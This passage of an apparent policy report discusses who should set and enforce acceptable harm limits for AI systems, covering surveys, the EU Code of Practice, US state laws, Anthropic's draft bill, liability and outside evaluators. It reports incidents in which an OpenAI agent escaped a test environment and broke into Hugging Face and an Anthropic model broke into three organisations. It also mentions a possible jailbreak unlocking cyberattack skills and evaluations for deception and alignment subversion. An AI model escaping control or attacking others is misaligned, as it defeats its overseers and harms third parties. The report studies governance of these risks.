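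p < B ÷ (B + H)

For the medical chatbot with a test limit of 1 in 9 million, this gives:

| How many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful delay | Highest acceptable chance of a wrongful release | Clean test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 27 million |
| 99 | 1% | 41 million |
| 999 | 0.1% | 62 million |

The usual 95% confidence level suits someone who thinks a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. This treats a confidence level as a probability, which is fair if every harm rate seemed equally plausible before the test. People who disagree about the ratio can settle the matter with relatively little extra testing, because raising the ratio more than fiftyfold only a little more than doubles the number of test conversations needed. Disagreement about the limit itself takes more testing to settle, since a limit ten times stricter requires ten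 times as many conversations.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks, and that each option has its own drawbacks and benefits. A patient may accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from a drug if the disease is otherwise untreatable, and refuse it if a safer drug exists. No number is acceptable in general, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the options being compared, and so on who lists them. A developer may compare releasing a chatbot now with never releasing it, while a regulator might add a third option, such as releasing it to adults only. Fischhoff and colleagues also examined expert judgement, comparison with existing risks and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and thought none good enough to use alone.

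A limit also affects who gets hurt. Suppose two versions of the medical chatbot have the same overall harm rate of ten dangerous answers a day. One makes its errors evenly across users, and the other makes nearly all of them in a language that the developer hardly tested. Whether the second is worse is a question about fairness that more testing won't answer.

### Public agencies in other industries

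Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies have to show they meet it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* also notes that manufacturers of food and medicines are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe.

The agencies set limits in different ways. American food regulators set maximum daily intakes for chemicals and maximum pesticide residues, and combine them with manufacturing rules and inspections. Danish regulators emphasize precaution more for high-risk products, within EU-wide residue limits. Medicines regulators weigh each drug's benefits against its risks, so they can approve a cancer drug with side effects they would not allow in a headache pill. American nuclear regulators use numerical targets, whereas British ones mostly judge,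 plant by plant, whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. International bodies publish standards for food and nuclear power but leave many details to national governments.

These precedents are stronger evidence that a public body should choose the limit than that the limit should be a number. They also suggest that governments may act late. The US introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dam failures.

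AI is harder to assign to a single regulator than any of the four industries. The same language model may give medical advice, write software and keep a lonely teenager company, and no existing agency has expertise in all of those uses. A medicines regulator could reasonably set the limit for incorrect dosing advice, but it would be poorly suited to setting one for cyberattacks.

### Developers, regulators, standards bodies and citizens

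Developers know their systems best because they see the test results first and can study real conversations that outsiders can't. They can also tighten a limit within days of discovering a new kind of attack. They already choose limits, though not always openly. In one company framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the threshold for weapons of mass destruction is AI that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. Depending on what "reliably" means, a model that helped novices succeed one time in five might not meet this threshold.

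But developers also profit from the systems they judge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises this objection to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for AI development to slow down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but Anthropic was winning that race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei may be sincere, but even sincere people underestimate risks that would be expensive to admit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps by Anthropic, so even Amodei does not seem to want developers to decide alone.

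Unlike developers, regulators answer to elected governments, and their rules bind reckless companies as well as careful ones. But they often have fewer people who understand the newest models, and their decisions can be as opaque as a company's. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes one such decision. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, a US export-control directive led the company to suspend access. Officials cited a possible jailbreak that could unlock cyberattack skills, which Anthropic disputed. The government gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and eventually lifted the restrictions. If there had been a published limit, outsiders could have argued about whether the model had exceeded it.

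Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, could give developers in every country one definition of harm and one way of measuring it, but their work so far offers little help in deciding how much harm to allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems than today's general-purpose models. One technique in an international standard is to assess how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A rich company could pass that test while exposing its users to great danger. Companies may also have too much influence over standards, because they can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings and most charities cannot. MLCommons, for example, chose its reference so that at least two existing models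 would earn a rating of "Good".

Citizens' panels have the best claim to speak for the people at risk. An organiser picks ordinary people, ideally by lot, and they hear from experts and discuss the question before making a recommendation. The members only have to judge whether a given harm rate is worth the benefits, not estimate the rate, so their limited knowledge of AI matters less than critics suggest. A bigger problem is that the organiser's choices, such as how to combine the members' answers, can determine the result. Suppose five members favour limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,500 because the most permissive member's figure dominates it. If everyone must consent, the limit is 1 in 10 million.

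Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* argues that regular public input leads to better policy and restores trust. It cites Taiwan, where trust rose after the government introduced new digital consultation tools and changed how it communicated. That finding comes from Audrey Tang, a former minister there. Also, a public that trusts its government more will not necessarily choose a better limit.

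### What 166 experts wanted

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and Oxford put the question to experts in the autumn of 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part. The survey had 98 statements, which respondents could rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 people responded to each statement about who should set thresholds:

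| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts rejected company control much more firmly than government control. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey). Asked whose input to seek, they ranked academic and research institutions first (1.43), ahead of AI companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). About a quarter of the respondents worked in academia, which may partly explain this ranking.

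They were much less sure how to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) got similar, lukewarm support. Basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02. The idea that thresholds should be numerical scored only 0.62, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The average was exactly zero on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release.

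The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to what experts think. More than half of those invited did not take part, and only 116 finished. About 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. An average near zero can mean that respondents were indifferent or that they were evenly split. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that they were. The answers are two years old, and experts may have changed their minds as AI systems have become more capable.

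### What surveys ask the public

Surveys about AI disasters tend to measure how likely people think one is, not how high a chance they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 50.5% on average. In a 2023 survey with similar wording, 1,321 AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

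Neither figure can serve as a limit. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 5% might both think 1 in 1,000 is the most anyone should accept. People surveyed about self-driving cars and X-rays did say what they would tolerate, but only for more familiar kinds of error.

Public consultations have the same gap. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked people to prioritise the risks of AI. CIP (2023) found that they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also worried about misuse and about relying too much on technology that nobody understands. These priorities are sensible, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. According to Citizens Foundation (2023), OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, and six participants later discussed the results with the company. OpenAI said it had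 considered the findings, so the participants had only an advisory role.

Open invitations also attract few people. Alongside their expert survey, Schuett and colleagues ran a consultation that anyone could join. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey.

It would be more useful to offer people a concrete trade-off. An organiser could describe three versions of a medical chatbot that has a million conversations a day:

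| Dangerous answers | Questions it refuses | Harm limit that the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a day | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One a day | 10% | 1 in a million |
| One every ten days | 40% | 1 in 10 million |

The refusal rates are invented, but a developer could measure real ones. A random survey of 1,000 people would estimate the share who prefer each version to within about 3 percentage points. A panel of 100 would be accurate only to within about 10 points, but its members would have time to question experts and change their minds. Using both would show whether people choose differently once they know more.

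### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit.

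These thresholds would limit capability rather than harm. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is about the same as if it were choosing evenly among ten possibilities, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and fairly objective, which would help companies that don't trust one another. But it doesn't account for safeguards. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one can run programs unsupervised and the other can only answer questions. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the danger but harder to score.

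OpenAI supports shared rules because, it argues, a cautious company falls behind without them. It says pausing the training of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". This is a good reason for companies to want an agreement, but Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those details, the limits would depend on the honesty of the companies that gain most from exceeding them.

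OpenAI's position on who should decide is also unclear. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on the limits, but they say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. In another statement, OpenAI asks governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. These positions are compatible if companies draft the limits and governments approve them, but someone would still have to work out how society decides its part.

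### The people who bear the risk

Domino and Weedon object that the debate concentrates on models and neglects people. They argue that lists of risks and red lines depend on human choices about what to name and measure, even though they look objective. In their view, experts who treat risk as a technical problem put technical fixes ahead of rights, accountability and remedies for people who have been harmed. In one of their examples, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the incident but excluded governance from its scope.

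Harm limits are vulnerable to this objection because they cover only the harms somebody chose to count. Ziosi and colleagues report that harms to fundamental rights are hard to translate into the language of risk management. If an AI system quietly ranks a job applicant lower because of ethnicity, the applicant will probably never complain, and nobody will think to invite them to a panel.

Random selection does not solve the problem either. If 1% of people belong to a group that a system is especially likely to harm, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. The organiser can reserve seats for such groups only if they know which groups they are.

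Some people would require the consent of everyone at risk. With millions of users, at least one person would almost certainly refuse, so this requirement would in effect ban the system. The UK Health and Safety Executive's cap on each person's risk gives people some of the same protection, but the people most exposed still have a strong claim to help choose the cap.

### Which part of the dispute evidence could settle

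Some of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers could ask developers, regulators and independent experts to forecast the harm rates of the same models, then compare the forecasts with the rates observed after release. If developers' forecasts were accurate for their competitors' models but too low for their own, that would be strong evidence that conflicts of interest distort their judgement. Researchers could also give ten citizens' panels the same evidence about the same chatbot. If the panels chose limits within a factor of three of one another, a single panel would be a reasonable guide to informed public opinion, but if their limits differed a hundredfold, the result would depend mostly on who was on the panel.

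On present evidence, the most defensible arrangement is for developers to supply the data, independent experts to estimate the risk, and a public agency to set the limit after hearing from a panel that includes the people most exposed to that risk. This is similar to the practice in other dangerous industries, and it keeps the final decision away from anyone who profits from a lax limit. It would work less well for models that people can download anywhere in the world, because a national agency answers only to its own country's voters.

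The rest of the disagreement is about values. Suppose everyone agreed that a medical chatbot would prevent 500 deaths a year among people who cannot see a doctor, and cause 50 among people who could have seen one. Some would approve it because it saves 450 lives overall. Others would object that nobody may impose those 50 deaths on people who never agreed to the risk.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a more risk-averse society tolerates a lower chance of immediate extinction, while a more patient one tolerates a higher chance because it cares more about the growth that follows if all goes well. Surveys can measure how patient and risk-averse people are, but they cannot determine how much risk today's adults should be allowed to accept on behalf of children too young to be asked.

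## Who answers when a limit is wrong or exceeded

Suppose a public agency limits the medical chatbot to one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations. The limit may be too lax, or the chatbot may exceed it. Even if the limit is sensible and the chatbot stays within it, a service with a million conversations a day can give ten dangerous answers a day, some of which will hurt people. So somebody has to justify the limit, somebody has to keep the chatbot within it, and somebody has to pay for the harm.

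AI developers now hold most of the first two duties in both the EU and the United States. Regulators check some of their work, but who has to pay is much less settled.

### Europe asks for reasons, not a number

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. A developer can therefore comply fully without stating a limit on harm.

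In exchange, the developer must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give it an unredacted copy. For each model, the developer must also explain in a report, normally due by the day of release, why the model's risks are acceptable (including the safety margin) and how it decided to go ahead.

The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful requirement, because it gives the regulator conditions to monitor. Suppose a developer calls a model's risk acceptable because it assumes that 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attempt at misuse. If monitoring later finds 1 in 1,000, the developer has to revise the report and can't easily claim the assumption never mattered.

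A developer that judges the risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or recall the model, or add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding.

Specific people have to take responsibility for these limits. In the arrangement the Code presumes adequate, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks from their work. Another executive, who cannot also run research or products, monitors those risks, and somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the process works. If the criteria prove too lax, an investigator will know whom to question, but the Code attaches no personal penalty to any of these roles.

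Developers also have to report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which rewards inattention. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own system had broken into Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have begun only then.

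### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. If it finds that a developer has broken them, it can fine the developer up to 3% of annual sales, or up to $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

The AI Office's first cases concern the summer's escapes, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the cases in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

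Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Its legal position is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as failures to assess the risks of internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the duty to keep risk acceptable may not cover the period in which the two models caused damage.

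As reported, neither case is about whether a company's criteria were too lax. Challenging lax criteria would be harder, because the Commission would have to argue that a justification was inadequate without an official number to compare it with, and it would need experts who could find the flaws in a company's argument. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

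### How California and New York define a catastrophe

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, contain numerical thresholds. They require developers to deal with catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The two figures are roughly consistent. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, 51 deaths would be valued at about $724 million. But both figures, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, give a severity without a probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also used a figure of 50 deaths for industrial sites, and judged such an accident intolerable at an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the American definition, a model with a 1 in 50 chance a year of killing 51 people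 and a model with a 1 in 50,000 chance could both pose a "catastrophic risk", and the figures don't indicate which a developer may release.

California's definition also leaves out most everyday harm because it counts only damage from a single incident. A chatbot that injured 3,650 people a year, one at a time, would not count as causing a catastrophe.

If anyone sets the missing probability, it is therefore the developer, in its own published safety framework. An obvious criticism of California's fine, up to $1 million for each violation, is that it penalizes developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose one company promises to give dangerous answers in fewer than 1 in a million conversations and reaches 2 in a million. Another promises "appropriate" safeguards and reaches 100 in a million. The first has violated its framework, but the second probably has not,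 even though its rate of dangerous answers is 50 times as high.

The fine is small, too. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour.

Still, this kind of law is useful under deep uncertainty because a court can decide whether a company kept its word without deciding how likely a disaster is. Publication also lets outsiders see whose promises are weak. The law would work better with a minimum standard, so that a company could not escape the duty by promising less.

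### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has been circulating a federal bill that would replace some of these state rules, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic said the bill represents the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft sets thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, and would let a court halt a model for 45 days.

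The conditions for a halt described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) are narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

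Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on that scale. In that phrase, only "material" bears on probability. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

The word "imminent" makes the test a poor fit for the dangers that a harm limit is meant to control. A cyberattack about to injure 60 people would easily qualify, but a court might well find nothing imminent about a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping to kill 10,000 people, even though that is an expected 100 deaths a year.

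Who has the burden of proof matters at least as much as the threshold. Suppose everyone agrees to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and experts' estimates for a new model run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Neither the developer nor the government can show whether the risk is above or below the limit. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, and stays on if the government has to prove that it is above. Europe's Code puts the burden on the developer but lightens it by letting the developer write the criteria, while Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government.

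Safety advocates attacked the draft on this point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

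The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standard for a safe model. If 50 people turned out to be the wrong number, Congress would have to change it.

Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved, because officials gave no clear standard of evidence when they restricted two of its models earlier in 2026. Hashim also thinks the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape containment improve on those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came straight from California law and that the draft would not absolve companies of liability. Cimino also said the company would rewrite the wording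 on state laws and that it may be time to reconsider the thresholds.

### Paying for harm below the limit

A fine goes to the government, not the person who was hurt. Victims usually have to sue for compensation, and the outcome depends on which liability rule the court applies.

Most American injury cases turn on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Under one well-known test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care.

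In an invented example, the medical chatbot at its limit gives 3,650 dangerous answers a year. If 1 in 100 of them causes an injury that costs $500,000, there are about 36 injuries a year, costing $18 million. One precaution would cost $2 million and prevent ten injuries that would have cost $5 million. Another would cost $10 million and prevent ten more.

Under either negligence or strict liability, a developer should take the $2 million precaution and skip the $10 million one. About 26 people a year will still be injured. Under negligence, the victims bear the $13 million in losses because the developer took reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays. A developer can therefore meet a harm limit and still owe a lot of money.

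Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care is, and developers could not leave other people to pay for their experiments. The company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it could each be liable for the whole loss. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous doctrine for risks of injury and property damage, and that stolen data may not qualify.

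Strict liability is also attractive when nobody knows the probabilities, because a court can measure the harm after it happens. The developer still has to guess the probability beforehand, but it has good reason to guess carefully because it is liable for the harm.

The case for strict liability is much stronger for some harms than for others. Hugging Face got nothing from the test in which OpenAI's agent attacked it, so it makes sense for OpenAI to bear the cost. But if a medical chatbot prevented 500 deaths a year and caused 50, its developer could owe 50 × $14.2 million = $710 million under strict liability, while the 500 survivors would pay only their subscriptions. The developer might then withdraw a product that saves far more people than it kills.

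Both rules also require proof that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is a rate. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people in a crisis injure themselves anyway, and 3 in 1,000 do so after a bad answer. Bad answers then cause one in three of the injuries that follow them. But a civil court normally asks whether the product more likely than not caused this particular injury, and the chance for any one victim is only 33%. If the victims have no other evidence, they could all lose, and the developer would pay nothing for harm that shows up in its own statistics. The same problem arises in court when toxicologists show that a chemical raises the rate of a common disease.

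### Whether meeting a limit should be a defence

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI will test some of this. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

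No official harm limit applies to ChatGPT, so the courts will have to judge its safety without one. A limit could greatly change the argument. OpenAI's researchers found 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If the official limit were 10 per 100,000, the company could cite its measured rate as evidence of care, and the states could answer that an average over all users reveals little about children. If the limit were 1, the states could use the same rate as evidence against the company.

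Developers would like compliance to be a complete defence. They can fairly say that a company that met a public standard did what the public asked of it. They can also argue that measuring harm creates evidence for people who sue, so a developer that gets no legal credit for measuring may prefer not to know its harm rate.

But a complete defence would remove the reason to do better than the limit. In the earlier example, the developer could skip the $2 million precaution because the chatbot already meets its limit, and ten more people would be injured each year. A limit also covers only the harms that somebody thought to count. And if developers wrote their own limits, as they mostly do now, a complete defence would let them decide how much harm they could cause without being liable.

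American courts generally treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive. Obeying the rule helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win. The same approach seems right for harm limits, provided that a public body set the limit and someone independent checked the rate of harm. A developer that learned the limit was too lax and kept quiet should lose the benefit of having complied.

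Congress may also change the rules directly. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft legislation that a House Democrat floated in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the systems' developers.

### Harm larger than the company

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has:

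expected payment = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the probability would prevent $500 million of expected harm. It would save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability would not help, since the developer would go bankrupt with or without it.

One remedy is to collect the money in advance. The government could charge a yearly fee equal to the part of the expected harm that the developer could never pay:

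fee = 0.001 × ($1,000 billion − $50 billion) = $950 million a year

Halving the probability would now save the developer $475 million in fees as well as the $25 million, which makes the safeguard well worth buying. Compulsory insurance would work similarly if insurers offered enough cover, but many are cutting back their coverage of AI.

Both remedies require somebody to estimate the probability of a disaster before it happens, which is the problem liability seemed to avoid. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fee could be anywhere from $9.5 million to $950 million. For disasters on this scale, protection has to come mainly from prevention, and the duty to stay under the limit matters far more than the duty to pay.

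### What outside assessors can see

A regulator or court needs independent evidence to judge whether a developer stayed under its limit. The EU Code requires independent evaluation of the most capable models, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. After release, developers must also give some outside evaluators free access to the strongest version of a model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. If a developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

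Anthropic's draft bill is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Letting developers choose their own evaluators could make a doubtful model much more likely to pass, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 30% chance of passing the model. A developer that could consult all five before hiring one would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding one that would pass it. A public agency could prevent this by assigning the evaluator.

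Testing a finished model just before release also misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from this, but its account of the incident is hard to fault.

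In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and two months later the company announced its first agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

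The assessors have less access to OpenAI than Altman pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge.

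Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters a lot because readers will be able to tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

The announced projects concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could show whether OpenAI's tests are sound, but checking a harm limit would require a random sample of real conversations that an outsider could grade. The published terms don't mention such a sample.

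### Who holds each duty

| Duty | Who holds it now | Evidence required | Sanction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the limit, EU | The developer, which writes its own criteria | A written justification to the AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales for breaching the AI Act | No number required, and no known case against lax criteria |
| Justify the limit, California | The developer, in its own framework | A published framework | None for a weak framework | **No minimum standard and no stated probability** |
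| Stay under the limit, EU | The developer, with named managers and overseers | A report on each model, outside evaluation and incident reports | The same fine | Research exemption, and incident deadlines that start only when the developer notices |
| Stay under the limit, California | The developer | Whatever its framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation | Vague promises are hard to break |
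| Pay for ordinary harm, US | The developer if it loses in court, otherwise the victim | Proof of causation and, usually, of negligence | Damages | Harm that shows up only in statistics |
| Pay for a catastrophe | The developer up to what it owns, then the victims or taxpayers | The same proof, after the event | Bankruptcy | **Nobody has to set aside enough money beforehand** |
| Check the developer's figures | Evaluators, on terms that the developer largely sets in the US | Depends on the access agreed | None for refusing access under OpenAI's voluntary scheme | **No outside check of harm rates in real conversations** |
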